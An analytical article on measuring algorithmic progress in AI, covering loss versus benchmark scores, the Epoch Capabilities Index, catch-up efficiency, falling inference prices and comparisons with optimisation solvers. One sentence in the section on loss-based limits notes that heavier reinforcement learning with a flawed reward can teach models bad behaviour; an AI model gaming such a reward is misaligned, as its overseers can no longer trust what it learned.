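| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss comparisons are meaningful only within a company. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3.

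### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scores taken after all training is complete avoid this problem, but people use them to measure two different rates of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the strongest models at a given compute budget.

Suppose a lab reaches some level of ability in 2024 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and another lab matches it a year later with 10²⁴. Catch-up progress is then tenfold. Tenfold progress at the frontier would mean that the new methods using 10²⁵ FLOP do as well as the old ones using 10²⁶. Catch-up progress doesn't imply this, and checking it would require a run of the old methods at 10²⁶, which normally nobody has done.

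Catch-up could easily be faster than progress at the frontier, because once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers (distillation), and rivals know that the result is possible. Catch-up determines how quickly a capability spreads to groups with less compute, while progress at the frontier determines how much the best models would still improve if compute stopped growing.

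### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. A test that separates this year's models is too easy for next year's, and on a very hard test a weak model and a much weaker one both score zero. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues join many tests into one scale by assuming that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

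score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the ImageNet fit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steep slope means scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

In a made-up example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the hard one and 88% on the easy one. Since σ(0) = 0.50 and σ(2) = 0.88, the easy benchmark lies 2 units below the hard one. Model Y was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 27%, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark and therefore 3 units below X. The formula predicts that Y would score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

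Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Shifting or stretching the whole scale wouldn't change any prediction, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale with larger numbers. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on that index.

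The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the median estimate was 0.54, so no small group of tests is responsible for the result. They also checked whether labs tune their models to the tests whose results they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those tests than on others, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks could have produced a gap that large.

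### From scores to compute

To turn capability into efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is what extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate k from families of models that differ in size but share the same training recipe, which removes the confusion between compute and the calendar that troubled the earlier fits. Then they calculate b for each model and see how fast it rises among the models that were the most capable when they came out. The answer is 0.297 units a year with k = 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

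e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is 1.77 log points a year, against about 1 for the 2012–2023 estimate from pretraining loss.

The rate of algorithmic progress is again r = s/k − g, where s is the yearly rise in capability at the frontier and g is the yearly rise in ln(F). An error in k therefore affects r as an error in β did in the earlier fits. Only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data to estimate k, and their estimates differ.

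| How k was estimated | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 7–50 |
| All models with known compute | 2.7-fold | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7–40 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. The estimate in the fourth row is probably too low because it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. In the last row, it is again hard to separate the effect of compute from that of the date. Together, the estimates suggest that progress at the frontier was somewhere between slow and fiftyfold a year, with a middle estimate of sixfold.

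All these estimates assume that k stays the same as methods improve. If new methods raise k, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers suggests they can, the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP is larger than the gain at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough models to test this assumption.

### The least compute for each score

Catch-up progress can be measured without these methods. In December 2025 one analyst combined scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, with training compute from Epoch AI's database, using only the more reliable compute estimates. For each score threshold, spaced 5 points apart, the analyst selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time.

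| Score to reach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Record-setting models | First to last record | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 5 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 5 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 9 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 8 |
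| 35 | 26-fold | 5 | January – September 2025 | 8 |
| 40 | 17-fold | 6 | January – September 2025 | 8 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February – September 2025 | 8 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 | August – September 2025 | 0 |
| 55 | 11-fold | 2 | August – September 2025 | 0 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 2 | August – September 2025 | 0 |

The median is 16-fold a year, or 2.8 log points, so the compute needed halved about every three months. The mean of the logarithms, weighted as in the last column, gives 57-fold, or a halving every two months. The analyst chose the weights by judgement, and the mean depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, without which it would be 25-fold. That row covers less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls about 330-fold, and extrapolating that fall to a full year gives the 30,000-fold figure.

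Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method on their own scale as a check. Their estimates of the yearly fall ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and they consider the method unreliable. As an example of the problem over short periods, they note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

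One critic argued that a method whose answers range from 2 to 30,000 can't be trusted, however large the dataset. The analyst agreed that nobody should rely on the exact figure, but replied that nearly all the rows lie above the threefold rate that many people had carried over from pretraining. The critic accepted that threefold was too low for catch-up. Overall, the analyst expected a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which covers most of the disagreement.

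The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because their makers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. Such models are easy to match with much less compute. The analyst removed both and recalculated. The median stayed at 16-fold and the mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

Many of the strongest models are missing from the data because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish their training compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may well have used less compute than Grok 3. If so, the line for that level should start lower and fall more slowly. The analyst acknowledged this but didn't try to estimate the missing figures. Leaving models out can also make progress look too slow, since an efficient missing model might have set a later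 record.

Developers tune later models more heavily to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time, so a small model from 2025 may be less able in general than a large one from 2023 with the same score. If the small model was trained on a large model's answers (distillation), its training compute doesn't include most of the compute that made it possible, and a group without access to a strong model couldn't repeat the saving.

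The last objection is that training compute is no longer a good stand-in for cost. Models that reason at length score higher but use far more compute for each answer, which the calculation leaves out. The analyst replied that learning to reason is a better method, as the transformer was, and that the cost of running a model on today's tasks is tiny in absolute terms. The cost may be tiny for test questions, but the critic was right that it matters for work people would pay for. It matters less to someone asking which groups could train such a model at all.

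In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest training compute of any model scoring at least 65, with a score of 65.9 and an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The critic predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, and gave an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The analyst's forecast of a 20-fold fall would have meant about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The date has passed, but the published scores can't be used to check the forecasts, because Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index and a score of 65 no longer represents the same ability. Checking them would require running small 2026 models on the 2025 version of the tests.

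### Loss or scores as the shared yardstick

Pachocki still prefers the loss, under the name log-perplexity. In November 2026 he proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on it, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He argues that the benchmarks from GPT-2's time were nearly useless by GPT-4, while the loss kept its meaning, and that abilities nobody had tested for appeared as it fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results started with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. Pachocki expects another set of new abilities at 0.68–0.70.

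Zvi accepts the account of mathematics but points out that everything improves over time, so the loss could fall while the ability rises without one causing the other. The models in Kaplan's table are a reason to take this objection seriously.

Pachocki admits other weaknesses. One is that some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss if the unpredictable part is 0.60, but only a sixth if it is 0.20. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small modern transformers, achieving this fall through compute alone would take about 1,700 times as much compute in the first case and 7 times as much in the second.

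Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because they use different test text and split it into tokens differently. If one model's tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and its loss is 0.80 per token, the total is 800. Another tokeniser may need only 800 tokens at a loss of 0.95, for a total of 760, so the second model predicts the file better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes removes the effect of the tokeniser. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's tokeniser and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, and Zvi quotes Microsoft as saying this is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

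Loss and capability scores also show different trends in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much. METR researchers have since suggested that differences in how well models use long outputs might explain the mismatch, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

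The simplest explanation for the faster fall in loss is a backlog of research. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Pachocki similarly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and gives a smaller part to AI's help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that kind of help at a rival. OpenAI published the losses but not the compute used to reach them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods.

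Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be, but objects to basing a limit on it. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, and a lab could make it look worse with little effort. 机器之心 gives two examples: changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, but a lab that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie. A cap on loss might also push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can teach bad behaviour. Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add scores taken after training.

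Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the figure and that much of the recent capability gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

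This supports rapid progress at the frontier but doesn't give a rate, because Anthropic published no compute figures for individual models. It also casts doubt on the compute figures used in the other estimates. If outsiders also overestimated the compute of strong models in 2024 and 2025, then the later models in the Rosetta Stone data were more efficient than they appear, and the sixfold estimate is too low. Overestimating the compute of the first model to reach a score instead makes the estimated rate of catch-up too high, because later models are compared with an inflated starting point.

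### A scale without a true unit

All these measures may share a deeper fault. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of them has a true unit. Temperature does, because a rise from 20 to 30 °C is as large as a rise from 30 to 40 °C. Without equal steps, nobody can say that AI progress has doubled in speed or that one new model was a bigger advance than another. Exam marks don't have equal steps either. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it would be silly to call that pupil 50% better.

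Equal steps on the Epoch index are defined by the S-shaped curve its designers chose. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is one unit of capability, and going from 73% to 88% is another. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the second step would be only about two-thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues found that the straight line fitted as well as the curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%, so the data can't be used to tell which steps are equal.

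Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad picture, since replacing each score with the model's rank gives a correlation of about 0.97. The larger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. People design new tests to separate the latest models, and around 2024 they began to add many tests of reasoning just as models learned to reason. Newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those from before 2024. If the fit doesn't account for the steeper slopes correctly, steady progress can look like a sudden acceleration.

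Epoch AI finds an acceleration, with the best score growing 90% faster after April 2024. It cites a similar change in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Lewis replies that the time-horizon tests also switch from short, simple tasks to long ones at about that point, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. This explanation fits the data but has not been demonstrated. Even without it, the evidence for an acceleration was not very strong. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

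Time horizons are measured in minutes, a real unit, but minutes are not necessarily a good scale for ability. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with their index, so the same steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the index is a 7.6-fold yearly increase in task length. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. If minutes measured ability directly, this one update would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Loss has the same problem, and Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which can be measured to the millisecond but is only loosely related to intelligence.

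This argument weakens catch-up estimates less than the others. They depend only on whether a later model does at least as well as an earlier one, and they are measured in FLOP, which is a true unit. Stretching or squeezing the index doesn't change which models pass a given mark or when they pass it. The average over several scores is less safe, because the steps of 5 and the weights both depend on the scale. The order of models can also change with the mix of tests. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the Rosetta Stone fit predicted and worse on one that uses images, so whether a later model does at least as well as an earlier one depends partly on how many coding tests the index contains.

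The sixfold estimate is more sensitive to unevenness in the capability scale. In r = s/k − g, stretching the whole scale evenly multiplies s and k by the same factor, so r stays the same. An uneven stretch cancels only if s and k come from the same part of the scale, but Ho and colleagues took k from the LLaMA families and s from the most capable models of each period. Their figures imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. With that growth and scores rising 0.55 units a year, progress would be 11-fold a year if k at the frontier were 0.14 instead of 0.168, and 3.5-fold if it were 0.20.

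## Measuring the falling cost of running a trained model

Most of the machine-learning measures so far count the compute used to train a model. Solver studies, by contrast, measure only the finished program. Koch and colleagues, for example, timed solvers on single instances and did not count the years of work spent developing them. The closest equivalent in machine learning is the cost of inference, which is running a trained model to get an answer. A lab pays to train a model once, but inference costs money every time a user asks a question.

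Outsiders can seldom count the operations behind a commercial model's answer, so they use prices. Sellers charge per token, with one price for the text a user sends and another for the text the model writes, including its step-by-step reasoning. The cost of an answer is therefore

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 500 tokens per answer. A newer one costs $1 per million but writes 5,000 tokens per answer, because it reasons at length. Ignoring input tokens, an answer costs half a cent from either model, even though the price per token has fallen tenfold.

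### Following the cheapest model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took the cheapest seller's token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI ran it on a benchmark. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software faults). The data include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

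They then kept only the best-value models, dropping any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. To the rest they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more. β₂ is the yearly change in ln(price) at a fixed score, so the price falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). The table gives these factors with their 90% intervals. Anyone can download and run open-weight models.

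| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | Every model | Every open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | – |

The main result is that the cost of running a trained model fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench interval is wide enough to include no fall.

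The measured fall in price depends heavily on which models are included. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, it is 4.6-fold a year among the best-value models and 1.2-fold among all models. Gundlach and colleagues explain that developers of the other models may have prioritised something else, such as speed, and that a buyer who cares about cost would choose from the best-value group anyway. That is reasonable, but keeping only the best-value models also steepens the trend. Suppose one model scores 60% for $1 and another scores 55% for $2. If the $2 model is released first, both models stay and the fit records a fall in price. If it is released second, the filter drops it and the fit misses the rise in price. The team also left out price rises that occurred when cheap sellers stopped offering old models.

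### Hardware, competition and methods

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept smaller profits or because the model needs less computation. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, since any company can sell access to them and competition should keep the price close to the cost of the chips. They then remove a hardware trend of 30% a year. For GPQA Diamond this gives

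4.60 × 0.7 = 3.22

They count the remaining 3.22-fold yearly fall as algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data. At that rate, the computation needed for a given score halves about every seven months. The 90% interval is 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year, which corresponds to halving times of about 19 months and four months. The table splits the price fall for best-value models, with log points in brackets.

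| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.15 (0.14) | 2.49 (0.91) |
| Hardware | 1.43 (0.36) | 1.43 (0.36) |
| Algorithms | 3.22 (1.17) | 3.28 (1.19) |
| Total | 5.32 (1.67) | 11.66 (2.46) |

The hardware row contains a small error. The cited trend is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which cuts hardware costs by 23% a year, but the row multiplies by 0.7, which assumes a 30% cut. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give an algorithmic factor of 3.54.

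The choice of trend matters more, because the one used here tracks arithmetic per dollar. If chips improved faster at running models than at arithmetic, as Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index suggests they recently have, part of the 3.2-fold gain came from better hardware.

The competition row is the least certain because it includes anything that made closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, including better methods that companies kept to themselves. On AIME, it accounts for more than a third of the total on a log scale. There is some direct evidence of competition on GPQA Diamond, where closed models scoring 40–60% suddenly became much cheaper and open ones did not.

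Gundlach and colleagues support the threefold figure by citing a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so the yearly factor is closer to 1.8.

### Why the estimates run from 2-fold to 900-fold

Other estimates of the same fall are mostly larger. In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token had fallen for models that matched earlier ones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses the cost per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a million tokens at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07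 in October 2024. A company blog post, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores to estimate how prices change at constant quality.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Annual rate (log points) |
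|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price at fixed scores | 9- to 900-fold | 2.20–6.80 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed index score | 30-fold | 3.40 |
| AI Index | Token price at GPT-3.5's level | 19-fold | 2.95 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question at fixed scores | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost per benchmark run at fixed scores | 5- to 12-fold | 1.67–2.46 |
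| Zhu | Token price at fixed quality | 2.1-fold | 0.73 |

Part of the spread comes from measuring the price per token instead of the cost per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 estimate ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Token prices can also understate the fall in cost. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The price per token rose, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, but it still fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

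The level of the score matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so an average over many scores depends on how many of them were reached recently. In their most striking example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. (The 75% is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report.)

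Profits may explain some of this pattern. The first company to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up, although Pplware notes that the Epoch researchers did not test this explanation. Sellers may also charge less than their costs. One reader of Roodman and Bye objected that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so subsidies account for some of the fall in price.

Estimates also differ by benchmark. Roodman and Bye report falls of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Leaked test questions and tuning to the test make a model look like better value than it is. When Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of such contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its size. This is because the distances between the models had changed,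 and an index that adjusts for quality depends on those distances. Lewis raised the same problem about capability scales.

Finally, the estimates apply to different buyers. Roodman and Bye assume someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu follows the whole range of models on sale, and that estimate is closer to the "every model" columns of Gundlach's table than to the best-value ones. Zhu also finds that the price of an unchanged model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, so a user who stays with the same model saves little.

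### Cheaper answers paid for in training

A developer can lower a model's running cost by spending more on training, for example by training a smaller model on more text. A falling price therefore does not always mean that total computation has fallen. Training a network with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and producing a token takes about 2N, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run.

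The scaling law gives the extra training compute this requires. As a made-up example, suppose that having too few parameters adds 0.10 to a model's loss, having too little text adds another 0.10, and both exponents are 1/3. Halving the number of parameters raises the first part to 0.10 × 2^(1/3) = 0.126. To keep the total at 0.20, the developer must reduce the text part to 0.074, which takes 2.5 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it rises by a factor of only 1.2.

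| Model size and running cost | Text needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 1/5 | 41 | 8.2 |
| 1/6 | 164 | 27 |

The first reductions in model size need little extra training to keep the loss the same, but later ones need far more. At one-eighth of the size, the part of the loss due to model size is 0.20 by itself, so no amount of training text can bring the total back down to its original level.

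Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, is another way to cut running costs, but the large model has to be trained first. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate the saving.

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that reducing inference compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly one to two orders of magnitude more training compute, according to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The last two rows of the table of made-up figures fall in that range, at 1.3 and 1.8 orders of magnitude.

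Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.5-fold a year. A lab that used all of that growth to make its models cheaper to run would cut its running cost 2.1- to 4.5-fold a year without better methods, and the algorithmic factor of 3.2 lies inside that range. In practice labs use much of the extra compute to raise scores. The catch-up figures also suggest that many developers reached old scores with less training compute, though distillation may account for some of that reduction. Gundlach and colleagues do not adjust for training compute, so nobody can tell from their data how much of the 3.2 came from better methods.

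Spending more on training pays off only if enough people use the model. If an extra $20 million of training cuts the cost of an answer from 0.2 to 0.1 cents, the developer recovers the money after 20 billion answers. That many answers is plausible for a popular chatbot but not for a specialised research model.

A model can also reach a higher score by reasoning for longer, so extra inference can substitute for training. The philosopher Toby Ord made a newer estimate of this trade-off, which Epoch AI discusses, from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half the first, Ord estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Each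 tenfold increase in inference is therefore equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training, which is the end of the older range that requires the most training.

The agreement only weakly supports either figure. Taken literally, the scores imply a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the charts have few points. Better reinforcement learning can also change the slope, and in one smaller study a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. A model cannot solve some tasks without more reinforcement learning, however long it reasons, so those tasks have no exchange rate.

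### The newest capabilities cost more to run

Although the cost of reaching a fixed score is falling, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark grew between 3- and 18-fold a year. The range is wide partly because it rests on few models, with seven record scores on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. In one extreme case they cite, OpenAI ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a cost of about $3,000 per task.

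The best model can become more expensive to run even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement in the score needs 100 times as much inference, the best model becomes ten times as expensive to run.

The share of progress in scores that came from this extra spending varies by benchmark. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a right answer, ln(score / (1 − score)), rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year at a constant price. A score of 50% would therefore rise to 79% after a year with no limit on price, and to 66% at a constant price. On the other two benchmarks, holding the price constant removed less than a fifth of the yearly gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run, contributed more to progress on those benchmarks.

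Zhu finds a similar tension among ordinary buyers in 2025 and 2026. Reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell, so the price of a completed task stopped falling.

Epoch AI argues that new capabilities do not stay expensive, because the cost of matching them falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If each year's best model costs r times as much to run as the previous year's, and the cost of reaching a fixed score falls f-fold a year, then the cost of matching today's best score will take ln(r)/ln(f) years to fall to what last year's best model cost to run at launch. That is about six months with r = 3 and f = 10, and nearly two years with r = 18 and f = 5. The wait may grow, because Epoch AI expects that models below some size cannot have strong general abilities, however well their developers distil them.

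## Putting the two fields on one scale

The measurements so far come as speed-ups, halving times and yearly falls in price, over periods from under two years to several decades. Annual rates in log points put them in one unit, although they still count different things. Two conversions show the arithmetic. Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold algorithmic speed-up for MILP solvers over about 20 years, so

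r = ln(50) / 20 = 3.912 / 20 = 0.196

and solvers became 1.22 times as fast each year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss halved every 8.4 months, which is 0.70 years, so

r = ln(2) / 0.70 = 0.693 / 0.70 = 0.990

and the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year.

| Measurement | Held fixed | Counted | Period | Annual rate (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
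| LP solvers | The PC and 56 instances that both generations solve | Seconds | 2001–2020 | 0.11 |
| MILP solvers | The PC and 105 instances that both generations solve | Seconds | 2001–2020 | 0.20 |
| Median algorithm family | Input size of 1 million | Proven steps | Since 1940 | 0.14 |
| Atari games | Score of an older program | Training samples | 2015–2020 | 0.46–0.83 |
| ImageNet, retrained networks | AlexNet's accuracy | Training FLOP | 2012–2019 | 0.52 |
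| ImageNet, fitted trend | Accuracy at any level | Training FLOP | From 2012 | 0.92 |
| Language models, fitted trend | Pretraining loss | Training FLOP | 2012–2023 | 0.99 |
| Language models, retrained and extrapolated | Pretraining loss | Training FLOP | 2012–2023 | 0.74 |
| The part of that gain that does not depend on scale | Pretraining loss | Training FLOP | 2012–2023 | 0.09 |
| Strongest language models | Combined benchmark score | Training FLOP | Up to 2025 | 1.77 |
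| Catch-up | Combined benchmark score | Training FLOP of the most frugal model | 2023–2025 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Running cost | Score on PhD-level science questions | Price, with cheaper hardware divided out | 2024–2025 | 1.17 |

Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024, with solvers, algorithm families and machine learning on one axis of doubling times. They say that better algorithms often effectively double the available compute every one to two years, which is 0.35–0.69 log points a year. The average solver rates in the table are slower and imply a doubling every 3.5 years for MILPs and every 6.3 years for LPs.

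### Which rows are comparable

Running cost is the closest counterpart to the solver rows. On that measure, language models appear to have improved about six times as fast as MILP solvers, but the figures for both need adjusting.

If multithreading accounts for a factor of 3 in the MILP gain, the factor of 50 drops to 17 and the rate to 0.14 log points a year. For language models the correction could be much larger, because extra training compute may have caused some of the fall in running cost. If labs had put all their extra training compute into reducing running cost, that would account for 0.74 to 1.50 log points a year. Subtracting this from 1.17 leaves between 0.43 and −0.33. Labs did not put all of it there, so the right deduction is smaller, but nobody has measured it.

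The ImageNet, pretraining and catch-up rows measure training compute, which has no counterpart in the solver studies. The pretraining rows also overlap, because the 0.09 rate is part of the 0.74, and 0.74 and 0.99 are two estimates of the same total. All three cover the same decade of research, so they are not separate evidence. The Atari row is separate because it counts samples, and newer methods can use far more compute per sample.

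Problem size may explain part of the remaining gap between the fields. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX improved by 0.21 log points a year on the average LP, but by at least 0.75 on models with more than 500,000 constraints. The language-model reconstruction has the same pattern, with 0.09 a year for gains that appear at any scale and 0.74 at the largest budgets. The solver averages for 2001–2020 use only instances small or easy enough for 2001 code, so comparing them with frontier training runs partly compares small problems with large ones.

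### Biases in opposite directions

The solver averages leave out the largest gains, which came on instances that no old solver could finish. Koch and colleagues also calculated trial speed-ups with those instances included. Over 20 years, the factor of 37 with a one-hour limit is 0.18 log points a year, and the factor of 335 with a 24-hour limit is 0.29. Even the factor of 8,125 from the heaviest penalty is only 0.45 a year, less than half the pretraining rate. This suggests that leaving out these instances does not explain the whole gap, although no finite penalty is right for an instance that the old code would never finish.

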